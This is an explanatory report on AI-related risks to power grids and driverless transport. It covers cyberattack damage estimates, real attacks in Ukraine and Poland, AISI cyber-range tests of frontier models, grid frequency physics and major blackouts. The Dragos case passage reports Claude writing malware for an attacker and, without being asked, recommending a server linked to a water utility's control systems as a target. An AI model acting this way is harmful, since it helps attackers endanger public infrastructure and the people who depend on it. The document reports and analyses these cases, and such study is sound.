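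Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University attribute conflicting results in this field partly to differences in how teams simulate a grid's response, including its use of reserves and load shedding. Many studies use artificial or outdated maps of the grid, and some give attackers unrealistic abilities. These flaws would often make attacks look too easy. But most studies also assume the grid is operating normally, and weaknesses often appear only when it is already under stress. An attack that did little on a mild day in April might cause a blackout during a January cold spell.

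Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, address a different question. They estimate how much AI adds to the expected damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, including attacks on power grids. For each kind, they multiply four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

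Suppose that four groups each try once every two years to cut off power to one million customers for a day, and that 5% of attempts succeed. With 2.5 people per customer and GovAI's implied daily cost, each success would do about $360 million in damage. The expected damage is 4 × 0.5 × 0.05 × $360 million, or $36 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by only 20%, the expected damage would roughly double to $75 million a year, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07.

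Murray and colleagues first used past cases and reports about active groups to estimate the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. For one kind of attack, nine security experts then estimated how each factor in that risk would change as AI systems solved harder tasks on two cybersecurity tests. For the other kinds, language models were asked to play the part of experts, and a human expert checked their answers for implausible values. The researchers then drew thousands of random values from the estimated ranges to produce an overall distribution of damage.

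In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time increased the expected damage. All four factors contributed, but none dominated across the models. The human experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The language models' estimates of the increases were generally smaller than the humans' and had less uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions, which is sensible because the figures depend so much on the opinions of nine people and on simulated experts.

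| | GovAI | Lloyd's, middle version | Murray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Find what $100 billion in damage would require | Estimate the cost of an extreme attack | Estimate how much AI adds to yearly damage |
| Extent | About 100 million people for a week | 93 million people for about eight days on average | Differs between the nine models |
| Costs | $100 billion in economic damage | $130 billion directly, $544 billion in total | Average damage per year, including years without a successful attack |
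| Treatment of difficulty | Coordination is the main limit | Assumes that the attack succeeds | Estimates a chance of success |

An average of $75 million a year and a possible loss of $544 billion can both be accurate, because the average includes all the attempts that fail.

### Attacks on real grids

Real attacks on power grids have done far less damage than any of these scenarios. In Ukraine on December 23, 2015, attackers entered the networks of three regional distribution companies and cut power to their customers. Staff drove to the substations, switched the equipment to manual control and closed the breakers by hand. They then ran the system without their usual control computers, which were still infected with malware. SANS warned that utilities more dependent on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way.

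*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), written by E-ISAC and SANS for the North American electricity industry, rates the effect on the power system as low because the blackout was short and affected a very small share of Ukraine's electricity users. It adds that the three power companies attacked would probably rate the effect as high or critical. They were still operating with limited capabilities when US investigators visited, long after power was restored.

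A second attack, in December 2016, cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) analyzes the malicious software that the attackers reportedly used. The earlier attackers had operated the companies' controls remotely, but this software could send commands to grid equipment by itself. Another part of the program was meant to interfere with protective devices, which might have led to physical damage while power was being restored, but it failed because of programming errors. Both Ukrainian attacks happened before modern language models existed.

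On December 29, 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team, attributed the attacks to a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) calls the attacks purely destructive and compares them to arson. *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) reports that they disrupted communications but didn't interrupt electricity generation or the heat supply.

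There was no blackout, according to the Polish government's website, gov.pl (2026), but Digital Affairs Minister Krzysztof Gawkowski said the country had come very close to one. Both could be true, because the attackers had reached industrial equipment as well as office computers, but a near miss is much harder to verify than an outage. In August 2026, after an investigation of more than three months, CERT Polska (2026) published an analysis of an attack on a second heat and power plant during the same campaign. The public may therefore not learn details of even a famous attack for months.

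Caracas lost power on January 3, 2026, while US special forces were seizing Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. The Conversation's *Hacking the Grid* describes a cyber operation against the networks that help run the city's infrastructure, but because the blackout coincided with a military raid, it is weak evidence of what hackers could achieve alone. That summer, Iranian hackers shut down a small British power plant for several days but did little damage, according to *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, an opinion article in the Washington Free Beacon. If the account is right, it illustrates that stopping one plant may not cause a blackout, since other plants can usually make up for a small loss.

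Hackers had not achieved a large-scale breach of the US grid by March 2026, according to McDonnell (2026) in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*. Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior official at the Department of Energy, told McDonnell that the grid's expansion to supply AI was giving adversaries more to attack.

Cyberattacks have cut power for a few hours, but nobody has yet used a cyberattack alone to keep a large region dark for days. Attackers may be able to do more than this record shows. States that have access to a rival's grid may be saving it for a war, and a government that wanted only to send a warning might choose a short blackout.

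### What AI adds now

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out long cyberattacks without human help. It uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

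| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | Never completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

The early failures on Cooling Tower are weak evidence of how well the models understood industrial equipment, because Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to the control system. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 did too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

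Newer models are better at cyberattacks in general. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed a cyberattack test called The Last Ones, according to The Decoder. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). These tests cover cyberattacks broadly, and skill at them doesn't necessarily carry over to attacking power grids.

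Open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading closed models on AISI's ranges. AISI considers this weaker evidence than its results on shorter tasks because it comes from fewer tests. It also doesn't assume that open models will match the latest advances as quickly. But if the gap stayed the same, within a year anyone could run an open model that matches today's best results on the ranges, and its developer couldn't withdraw copies that people had already downloaded.

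The simulated networks are easier to attack than most real utilities. The attacker begins with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI's tests have also had no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. A model that succeeded in 30% of attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, but in a real utility the first failed try might alert the staff, who could then disconnect the affected computers. AISI plans to add active defences to future simulated networks.

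The ranges also don't test most of what makes a blackout large. Each consists of one small network, whereas GovAI's scenario would require attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. And taking over a control system doesn't guarantee a long blackout, as the Ukrainian engineers showed when they restored power by hand.

An intrusion at a water utility shows how AI can help an attacker approach a control system. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. *AI in the Breach*, a May 2026 report by Dragos, an industrial security company that helped investigate, describes how Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models analysed the stolen data.

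Dragos examined more than 350 files, mostly malicious programs that AI had written. One was 17,000 lines long, and Claude repeatedly revised it when parts didn't work. Dragos estimates that this reduced days or weeks of software development to hours. The attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems. *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), from WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing centre, notes that the attacker hadn't explicitly asked the AI to look for such systems. Within hours of gaining access to the utility's office network, Claude nevertheless identified a server connected to the industrial side and recommended it as a target.

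Claude's attempts to log in to that server failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. The techniques were well known. Dragos says that current models don't give attackers new capabilities against industrial equipment, and that it hasn't seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. Dragos sells tools for monitoring industrial networks, so its advice to invest in monitoring deserves some caution. Its conclusion that AI added no new industrial capability is more persuasive, because a more alarming one would have been better for its business.

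The Mexican campaign is also relevant to coordination, because one attacker with help from AI broke into several organisations within about three months. But thieves can steal data from one organisation at a time, while a huge blackout requires many control systems to fail together and stay out of action. The campaign is therefore better evidence that AI can help with the early stages of an attack than that it can run the whole operation.

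Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, said in Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that AI was increasing the scale of existing weaknesses in software and automation without creating entirely new cyber risks. Existing weaknesses can still be dangerous at a larger scale. The newsletter writer Snyder reports in *Time To Get Prepared?* that US agencies warned on August 19 about AI-generated programs aimed at a widely used industrial controller, but adds that attacks on such equipment had not led to reports of widespread outages. Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, considers AI-assisted attacks less serious than people like to imagine but worse than most realize, according to Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, a Romanian account of a Financial Times article.

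AISI's results also suggest that assessments like these can soon go out of date. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that AI models could complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than that trend predicted.

### Blackouts without an attacker

The data centres that run AI and other online services can disturb a grid by disconnecting from it. On July 10, 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused six brief voltage disturbances in less than a minute and a half. About 60 data centres switched to backup power, though no AI system made that decision. This suddenly removed around 1,500 megawatts of demand, about as much as a large power station produces. Operators had to bring the voltage back down, but the grid kept running.

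Voltage dips can damage computers, so data centres have equipment that switches them to batteries and generators. Some of this equipment counts the dips and, after several in quick succession, keeps the site on backup power until staff reconnect it. This is a sensible precaution for one data centre, but when dozens have similar settings, a single fault can disconnect them all, which is called a common-cause failure. Trading firms' automatic pauses created a similar problem in the 2010 flash crash.

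The danger grows with the size of the data centres, even if faults on the grid stay the same. A fault that disconnects 60 sites removes 1,500 megawatts of demand if each uses 25 megawatts, and 6,000 if each uses 100. The larger loss leaves a much larger surplus of supply, and voltage and frequency may rise enough for power stations to disconnect to protect themselves. If too many disconnect, the surplus becomes a shortage. Data centres can reduce the risk by staying connected through brief voltage dips and by returning to the grid in stages, since 6,000 megawatts of demand returning at once would also disrupt the grid.

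An AI system that helps operate the grid could also make a harmful mistake. Operators use forecasts for the next few hours to balance supply and demand, and longer-term ones to decide how much reserve capacity to schedule. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that AI can improve these forecasts by finding complex patterns in weather, holidays and human behaviour, sometimes for individual neighbourhoods or buildings. Better forecasts make blackouts less likely, so an occasional error by an AI system isn't in itself a reason to prefer older methods.

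Errors shared by several operators are more worrying. Suppose a model predicts demand of 40,000 megawatts on a hot evening, and the operator schedules 42,000. If demand reaches 43,000, the region is 1,000 megawatts short, but it can probably buy that much from a neighbour. If the neighbour uses the same model, and the model has also underestimated the heatwave's effect there, the neighbour may have nothing to sell. Both operators might then have to cut off customers, although either could have coped if only its own forecast had been wrong.

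Attackers could also cause errors by corrupting the data that an AI system learns from. According to Utility Dive, the US Department of Energy warned that this could give a model a false picture of normal operation. In one of the department's examples, a model that should detect wear in oil and gas equipment never recommends maintenance. A similar fault in a power company's system could be harder to notice than a bad forecast. Operators can see within seconds that demand is higher than expected, but a worn transformer may seem to work normally until it fails.

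## How power grids keep a blackout regional

For the first few seconds after a power station fails, the remaining generators supply the missing energy from their heavy spinning parts, which act as flywheels. This slows the generators, so the grid's frequency falls. At very low speeds turbines can vibrate badly enough to break, so protective relays disconnect them. That removes more supply and makes the frequency fall faster, so the grid's defences may have only seconds to restore the balance between supply and demand.

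### How fast the frequency falls

Engineers can estimate the initial rate from the size of the loss and the size of the grid:

df/dt = f₀ × ΔP ÷ (2 × H × S)

- df/dt is the rate at which the frequency changes, in hertz (cycles per second) per second.
- f₀ is the normal frequency, which is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America.
- ΔP is the gap between supply and demand, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts.
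- S is the total capacity of the generators that are running, in gigawatts.
- H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the spinning machines could supply their full capacity from their stored energy alone.

Suppose a 50 Hz grid has 30 GW of generators running, with an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds, and loses 3 GW of supply. Its frequency falls at 50 × 3 ÷ (2 × 4 × 30), or 0.625 Hz per second, and reaches 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds. In a 300 GW grid with the same H, the frequency takes 16 seconds to fall that far after the same loss. The example ignores reserves, which would slow the fall.

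The formula has a factor of 2 because a spinning machine's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so a 2% drop in speed releases about 4% of the energy. The 30 GW grid stores 4 × 30 = 120 gigawatt-seconds. A fall from 50 to 49 Hz releases about 4.8 gigawatt-seconds, enough to cover a 3 GW shortage for 1.6 seconds.

### From reserves to restart

As a first defence, some power stations and batteries run below their full output, and automatic controllers raise it when the frequency drops. If these reserves increased steadily in both grids and replaced the missing 3 GW after 30 seconds, the large grid's frequency would level off at about 49.06 Hz. The small grid's frequency would still fall to 49 Hz in about 1.6 seconds, when the reserves had replaced only about 5% of the missing power.

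Protective relays disconnect individual lines and machines that develop faults. A common type of line relay divides the voltage by the current. A nearby short circuit makes this ratio drop sharply, and the relay disconnects the line before the fault damages other equipment. A severe overload can also lower the ratio. If the voltage falls by 20% and the current doubles, the ratio drops to 40% of its earlier value, and the relay may disconnect a line that has no fault. The power then shifts to other lines, so relays can spread a cascade as well as stop one.

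If the reserves are too small or too slow, automatic load shedding disconnects some customers. In continental Europe this normally begins at 49 Hz. If the 30 GW grid sheds 1.5 GW of demand at 49 Hz, the frequency falls half as fast. If it sheds another 1.5 GW at 48.8 Hz, about 0.6 seconds later, supply matches demand again. Customers who account for roughly a tenth of demand have lost power, but the rest of the grid is still running.

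Islanding splits the grid into parts that run, or fail, separately. It can protect a region from failures elsewhere, but only if the region can balance its own supply and demand. An island with 8 GW of generation and 10 GW of demand must quickly disconnect 2 GW of demand, and one with the figures reversed must cut its generation by 2 GW just as quickly.

Direct-current (DC) links can connect two grids without joining their frequencies. Ordinary lines carry alternating current (AC), so the generators at both ends have to turn in step. A DC link converts the current at one end and converts it back at the other, and it transfers the amount of power its controller is set to. A frequency drop on one side therefore doesn't automatically pull power from the other. This protects the neighbouring grid, but the link sends extra power to the grid in trouble only if somebody has programmed it to do so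 or changes its setting.

If all of this fails, operators have to restart the grid. Most power stations need electricity for their own pumps and controls, so operators begin with a neighbour's supply or with "black-start" plants, often hydroelectric, that can start without outside power. They use this power to energise nearby lines and start other plants, and they reconnect customers in small blocks. They join the resulting islands once their frequencies match. Frequency is less stable in small islands. Connecting a 50-megawatt district to a 500-megawatt island makes the frequency drop as fast as losing 3 gigawatts of generation does in a 30-gigawatt grid.

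### The trade-off in grid size

A larger grid has more stored energy and more sources of reserve power, so it can absorb the loss of any one power station more easily. But a cascade can also spread along more lines and reach more customers. The advantage in absorbing failures disappears if the initial failure grows with the grid, as it might if generators everywhere used the same faulty control software.

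| Initial loss | Time to 49 Hz in a 30 GW grid | Time to 49 Hz in a 300 GW grid |
|---|---|---|
| 3 GW | 1.6 seconds | 16 seconds |
| A tenth of all generation | 1.6 seconds | 1.6 seconds |

Splitting the 300 GW grid into ten separate grids would stop an ordinary cascade from crossing between them, but each would then have to withstand a 3 GW loss alone. Operators of large grids try to get the benefits of both arrangements by keeping the grid connected in normal times and splitting it in an emergency. This is harder than maintaining a permanent boundary because the split has to happen quickly and leave islands that can keep running on their own.

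### Four large blackouts

Four blackouts show how differently these defences can perform. AI had no known role in any of them.

| Blackout | Main cause | Boundary | Affected | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, August 14, 2003 | Line failures and computer trouble in Ohio, then overloads | Relays disconnected lines around the north-east | About 50 million people | Up to four days in parts of the US, with rolling cuts in Ontario for over a week |
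| Europe, November 4, 2006 | A line switched off in Germany, and poor coordination | The grid split into three islands | More than 15 million households | About an hour |
| Texas, February 2021 | Cold weather disabled power stations and gas supplies | Weak DC links to other grids | More than 4.5 million homes and businesses | Up to several days |
| Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025 | High voltage disconnected generators | Lines to France and Morocco disconnected | More than 50 million people | Up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain |

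The 2003 blackout began slowly. Power lines in Ohio failed after touching trees, while the local utility, FirstEnergy, was having computer failures. *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, the Los Angeles Times' account of the official inquiry, says cutting demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the wider problems. Instead, more lines overloaded, and shortly after 4 p.m. the failures began to spread faster than anybody could respond.

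The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how the last direct line between northern Ohio and the east failed at 4:10:38 p.m. Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit then drew their power through Ontario, and the flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 300 megawatts to 3,700. Automatic load shedding cut about 1,750 megawatts around Cleveland, too little to stop the frequency from falling. In Detroit the frequency was soon dropping by 2 Hz per second. If H was 4 seconds there, the formula gives a shortage of about 27% of the capacity still running.

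About six seconds after that line failed, the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid. The boundary formed where relays disconnected lines as the surge passed through them, without any operator choosing it. Two of these lines, 177 and 207 miles long, ran between Pennsylvania and New York. Relays on long lines respond to a wider range of readings, so a surge is more likely to trigger them. Far north-western Ontario escaped the blackout because relays had disconnected two 104-mile lines that linked it to the rest of the province.

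The separation left about 3,700 megawatts of surplus generation on the southern and western side, where the frequency was 60.3 Hz and the grid kept running. The north-east lacked that power and broke into smaller islands, most of which lost power. The separation protected the larger part of the grid but harmed the part that was already short of power, much as a smaller group of banks protects outsiders but has fewer funds to absorb its own losses.

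In 2006, a German operator switched off a 380-kilovolt line so that a cruise ship could pass under it. Other lines then disconnected, and the continental grid split into three islands, all of which survived. Li, Sun and Chen (2007) attribute this sequence of events to overloads and poor coordination between grid operators. According to Modern Power Systems, the western and south-eastern islands were short of power, while the north-eastern one had too much.

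Reserves and load shedding restored the frequency in the two islands that were short of power, according to the *Interim Report* (2006) by UCTE, the association of continental grid operators. *Mobilisation of actors to investigate blackout of 4 November* (2006), an Agence Europe news report, puts the outage between 10 and 11 p.m. and gives an early figure of 10 million people affected, but UCTE counted more than 15 million households. At 2.5 people per household, that is about 38 million people, or 8% of the 450 million the grid served in 23 countries (EPRG, 2024).

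A switching decision in northern Germany therefore cut power to homes across western Europe, which couldn't have happened if each country had run a separate grid. But the grid's size also gave operators reserves to draw on, and no island collapsed completely. EPRG points out that demand was fairly low because it was a Saturday night. The same split might have been harder to withstand on a cold weekday evening.

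Most of Texas runs on its own grid, which could import little power in February 2021 because its DC links to neighbouring grids could carry only about 1.2 GW. Extreme cold that month disabled power stations and the gas supplies that many of them needed. The grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, many more generators would have disconnected, and much of the grid might have needed a black start, which is a restart from shutdown without outside power.

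Operators prevented a total collapse by ordering up to 20 GW of load shedding, or deliberate power cuts. The power stations that had gone offline didn't return for days, and utilities couldn't rotate the cuts fairly because so many circuits supplied hospitals and other essential services. Some homes went without heat for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

Even at full capacity, the links could have covered only about 6% of a 20 GW shortage. Stronger links would have helped, but by less than their capacity suggests, because the storm had also left neighbouring grids to the north and east short of power. The most useful imports would have had to come from outside the cold region. The neighbouring grids made much smaller cuts, partly because they could import power from further east.

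### Why load shedding failed in Spain and Portugal

The blackout of April 28, 2025, began with too much voltage. Frequency is almost the same throughout a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place. Operators control voltage partly through reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and electrical equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and lightly loaded power lines raise it by producing reactive power.

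Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. If a plant producing 500 megawatts absorbed 100 units of reactive power, it would absorb 50 when its output fell to 250 megawatts, and none after it disconnected. Each cut in output therefore meant that plants absorbed less reactive power, which raised the voltage even if it was already too high. Once the voltage passed a certain level, relays began to disconnect generators, which raised it further.

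The following timeline comes from *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which describes the full 472-page report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts of generation |
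| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The AC lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The DC link to France stops |

Automatic load shedding worked as designed, cutting demand as the frequency fell. But the frequency was falling because high voltage kept disconnecting generators, and cutting demand did not lower the voltage. It may even have raised the voltage, because disconnecting customers leaves power lines more lightly loaded. A Spanish government report suggested that this had contributed to the surge, according to Enlit World.

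Load shedding can also remove supply. Suppose a district uses 50 megawatts and its rooftop solar panels produce 40. Disconnecting the district relieves the grid by only 10 megawatts. If the panels produce 60, disconnecting the district makes the shortage 10 megawatts worse. The expert panel recommended that load-shedding schemes account for such generation, but as a general improvement rather than a remedy for a main cause of the blackout.

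Spain's grid had little room for the voltage to rise. The usual European limit for this part of the grid is 420 kilovolts, but Spain allowed up to 435. Some generators had to stay connected only up to 435 kilovolts, and some disconnected at lower voltages because their relays were set incorrectly. Operators had shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, but only about 58% of that capacity was in use at 12:32. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and didn't have time.

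The panel's simulations indicate that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia would not have stopped Spain and Portugal from losing synchronism with the rest of Europe. This is strong evidence that the frequency formula is not a complete test of a grid's safety, since a grid can have enough inertia and reserves to withstand the loss of a large power station and still fail because of its voltage.

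The European incident classification system was also designed for slower events. It counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. The blog post *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), which reproduces part of the final report, notes that voltage exceeded 110% of its nominal level for 16 seconds. The grid therefore collapsed before the high voltage that caused the collapse had lasted long enough to count as a violation.

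The Spanish and Portuguese grids had also separated from the rest of Europe on July 24, 2021, for about an hour. ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* says that some customers lost power but the system suffered no major damage. That separation left the peninsula short of imported power, a shortage that load shedding can correct. In 2025, the grids separated at the same boundary, but the Iberian grid was already failing.

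The rest of Europe was almost unaffected in 2025. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* credits the protective devices that separated the peninsula before the loss of synchronism could spread. The DC link was less helpful to Spain because its controller was set to a fixed amount of power, so it kept exporting to France for about three seconds after the AC lines had disconnected. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), defends the fixed setting as an effective way to reduce earlier swings in the grid and says it didn't deprive Spain of any European support.

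ENTSO-E called the blackout the first of its kind, but excessive voltage is a danger outside Spain too. In April 2026, another ENTSO-E investigation found that it had caused a blackout in North Macedonia, according to Balkan Green Energy News.

### What an attacker or a faulty AI controller could weaken

All of these defences depend on accurate measurements, suitable settings or working communications, so an attacker could weaken them without destroying any generators. The Spanish blackout shows that bad relay settings can do serious harm even if nobody chose them maliciously. The computer failures in Ohio hid a problem from operators, as an attack could, although investigators found no sign of deliberate tampering.

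Bad information can leave a grid short of reserves. If false readings showed that batteries were full when they were nearly empty, operators might schedule too few other reserves. An AI controller could cause the same shortage by mistake, for example by underestimating evening demand and selling the batteries' energy in the afternoon. In *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026) survey threats including false measurements and manipulated demand. They warn that assessing physical, operational and digital weaknesses separately can miss the damage from simultaneous failures.

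Load shedding is harder to disable from one place because many of the relays that trigger it measure the frequency locally and act without instructions from a control centre. An attacker who took over the control centre would not automatically control them. That protection is weaker if the relays share a software flaw, or if one maintenance system can change all their settings.

Small generators create a similar trade-off. The United States has more than five million solar installations. Stockton (2025), in *Surfing the Wave*, argues that spreading generation across so many sites forces attackers to disable more targets, but warns that a weakness many sites share could let an attacker stop production in several regions at once. The number of sites is therefore a poor measure of safety, since five million installations that depend on three companies' control systems may offer little more protection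 than three large power stations.

A faulty AI controller could cause trouble with access to only part of the grid. Suppose one company's AI manages 10,000 commercial batteries, each supplying 0.3 megawatts. If it reacts to a sudden price change by switching them all off at once, the grid loses 3 GW, the same as in the worked example. Ordinary automation can already cause smaller disruptions of this kind. Enlit World reports that the expert panel warned about rapid changes in output, such as solar plants cutting production when prices turn negative.

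A limit on how quickly each site can change its output would make such an error less dangerous. If the batteries took ten minutes to switch off, the grid would lose only 5 megawatts per second, and reserves could replace the power as it disappeared. The limit should be built into equipment that the AI can't reprogram. For the same reason, protective relays should have their own sensors and not depend on data from the AI.

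Islanding can limit the damage from an attack as well as an accident. Stockton recommends small local grids that can keep hospitals and military bases running when the main grid fails. He also suggests that advanced batteries could help restart the system. A local grid needs its own controls and enough local power. If it used the same AI controller as the main grid, it might fail for the same reason.

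### Repairing equipment and working by hand

Spain and Portugal restored power to everyone in less than a day, despite many problems. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) describes how Spain received power from France and Morocco early on, while Portugal began with two black-start plants and later received help from Spain. Red Eléctrica called the links to other countries crucial to the recovery.

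Attempts to build islands from local power stations failed in several Spanish regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to re-energise those areas from neighbouring ones. Some black-start plants were hard to start, voice communications failed at power stations and local distribution companies, and uncontrollable solar generation made small islands unstable. The panel recommended testing black-start plants every three years and giving key sites at least 24 hours of communications that don't depend on public networks.

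These problems would be worse after an attack, because staff would have to find out which controls they could trust before using them. Even a plant that could start might have no working transformer to connect it to the grid. The largest transformers weigh hundreds of tons, and a replacement must match the voltage and layout of its site. Some utilities keep spares or share them with others, but moving and installing one can still take weeks.

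Suppose a substation has three transformers, each able to carry half of the substation's peak demand. If one fails, the other two can still supply everybody. If two fail, the substation can meet only half of peak demand, so customers might have to take turns having power at busy times. A single spare would restore full service within weeks, even if a second replacement took a year or more. But if attackers damaged two transformers at each of ten such substations and the region had only two spares, eight substations would remain at half capacity. Spares help most when the damage is limited or the neighbours who share them are unharmed.

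Operators can shorten a blackout by running the grid manually when the equipment works but its computers don't, as they did in Ukraine in 2015. A utility can prepare for this by keeping local switches, paper diagrams and enough trained people. If it gets rid of them because an AI system normally runs the network, a software failure that would have caused a blackout of a few hours could cause one that lasts for days.

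People are much less useful during the cascade. Spanish operators had about a minute to connect the remaining reactors and couldn't do it in time, and the panel recommended automating the reactors. The safest arrangement is therefore simple automatic devices for the first seconds and manual controls for the hours that follow, with neither dependent on the AI system that normally manages the grid.

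## Failures in automated and air transport

Most vehicles, such as trains and cars, can usually stop if they lose information or control, which engineers call a fail-safe stop. A power grid lacks this defence because it has to balance supply and demand every second. A fail-safe stop turns the danger of a collision into a delay, much as load shedding turns the danger of a total blackout into a smaller blackout.

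### How a fail-safe stop works

Railways have used fail-safe stops for more than a century. In a traditional track circuit, a weak electric current runs through the rails and holds a switch closed, which allows the signal to show green. When a train enters that section of track, its wheels connect the two rails and divert the current, so the switch opens and the signal turns red. A broken wire or a dead battery also cuts the current and turns the signal red. Drivers then stop for a train that isn't there, which causes delays but is much safer than a green signal on an occupied track.

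Whether a stop prevents more harm than it causes depends on how long it lasts and who is stuck behind it. Suppose a driverless car can't interpret a junction, and driving on would carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash that does $100,000 of damage, an expected cost of $10. If stopping delays five people whose time is worth $30 an hour, each minute costs $2.50, so waiting makes sense for up to four minutes. If it delays 100 people, each minute costs $50, and a stop longer than 12 seconds does more harm than good. Blocking an ambulance could do far more harm than either delay.

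The way a vehicle stops can also cause harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Leaving the traffic lane is normally sensible after a crash, but the software had misjudged what had happened. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company changed the software in 950 cars.

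Attackers can exploit a fail-safe stop if it is too easy to trigger. In August 2023, unauthorised radio signals set off the emergency stop on about 20 trains in north-western Poland, though AI had no known role. Nobody was hurt, and trains were running again within hours, so the stop protected people even when someone misused it.

### When driverless taxis stop together

A driverless taxi steers and brakes with its own computers, but the fleet depends on several outside services.

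| Dependence | What it provides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | The position of lanes, kerbs and signals | Every car that uses a wrong map can make the same mistake |
| Mobile network | Contact between the cars and the company | All the cars in one area can lose contact together |
| Remote staff | Advice when a car is unsure | Many requests at once create a queue |
| Shared software | The driving decisions | One fault can affect cars in every part of a city |

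In August 2023, about ten Cruise taxis stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked traffic. Cruise blamed a mobile network overloaded by a music festival on the other side of the city. The sensors and brakes were working, but the cars couldn't get help from remote staff quickly enough.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service that evening and resumed it the next day. News reports described blocked streets but no injuries.

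According to Waymo, its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but some first sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the cars waited in the road. Waymo did not say in its account how many cars stopped.

Such a backlog can form suddenly. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and 20 remote workers, who each answer one request a minute. On a normal day, each car needs help once every two hours of driving, so the staff receive about seven requests a minute and answer almost immediately. During a power cut, each car needs help after every 20 minutes of driving. If all 800 cars were moving, they would send 40 requests a minute, twice as many as the staff can answer. The queue grows until only 400 cars are moving, sending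 the 20 requests a minute that the staff can handle. The other 400 are stopped, and each waits about 20 minutes for an answer.

Waymo could clear this queue by doubling the staff or halving the number of requests, and it chose to reduce the need for requests. It said it would update its emergency plans and give its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This second change makes stops shorter and less common but removes a human check at some junctions, so it is an improvement only if the software is usually right. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the service, said it was looking into the stoppages.

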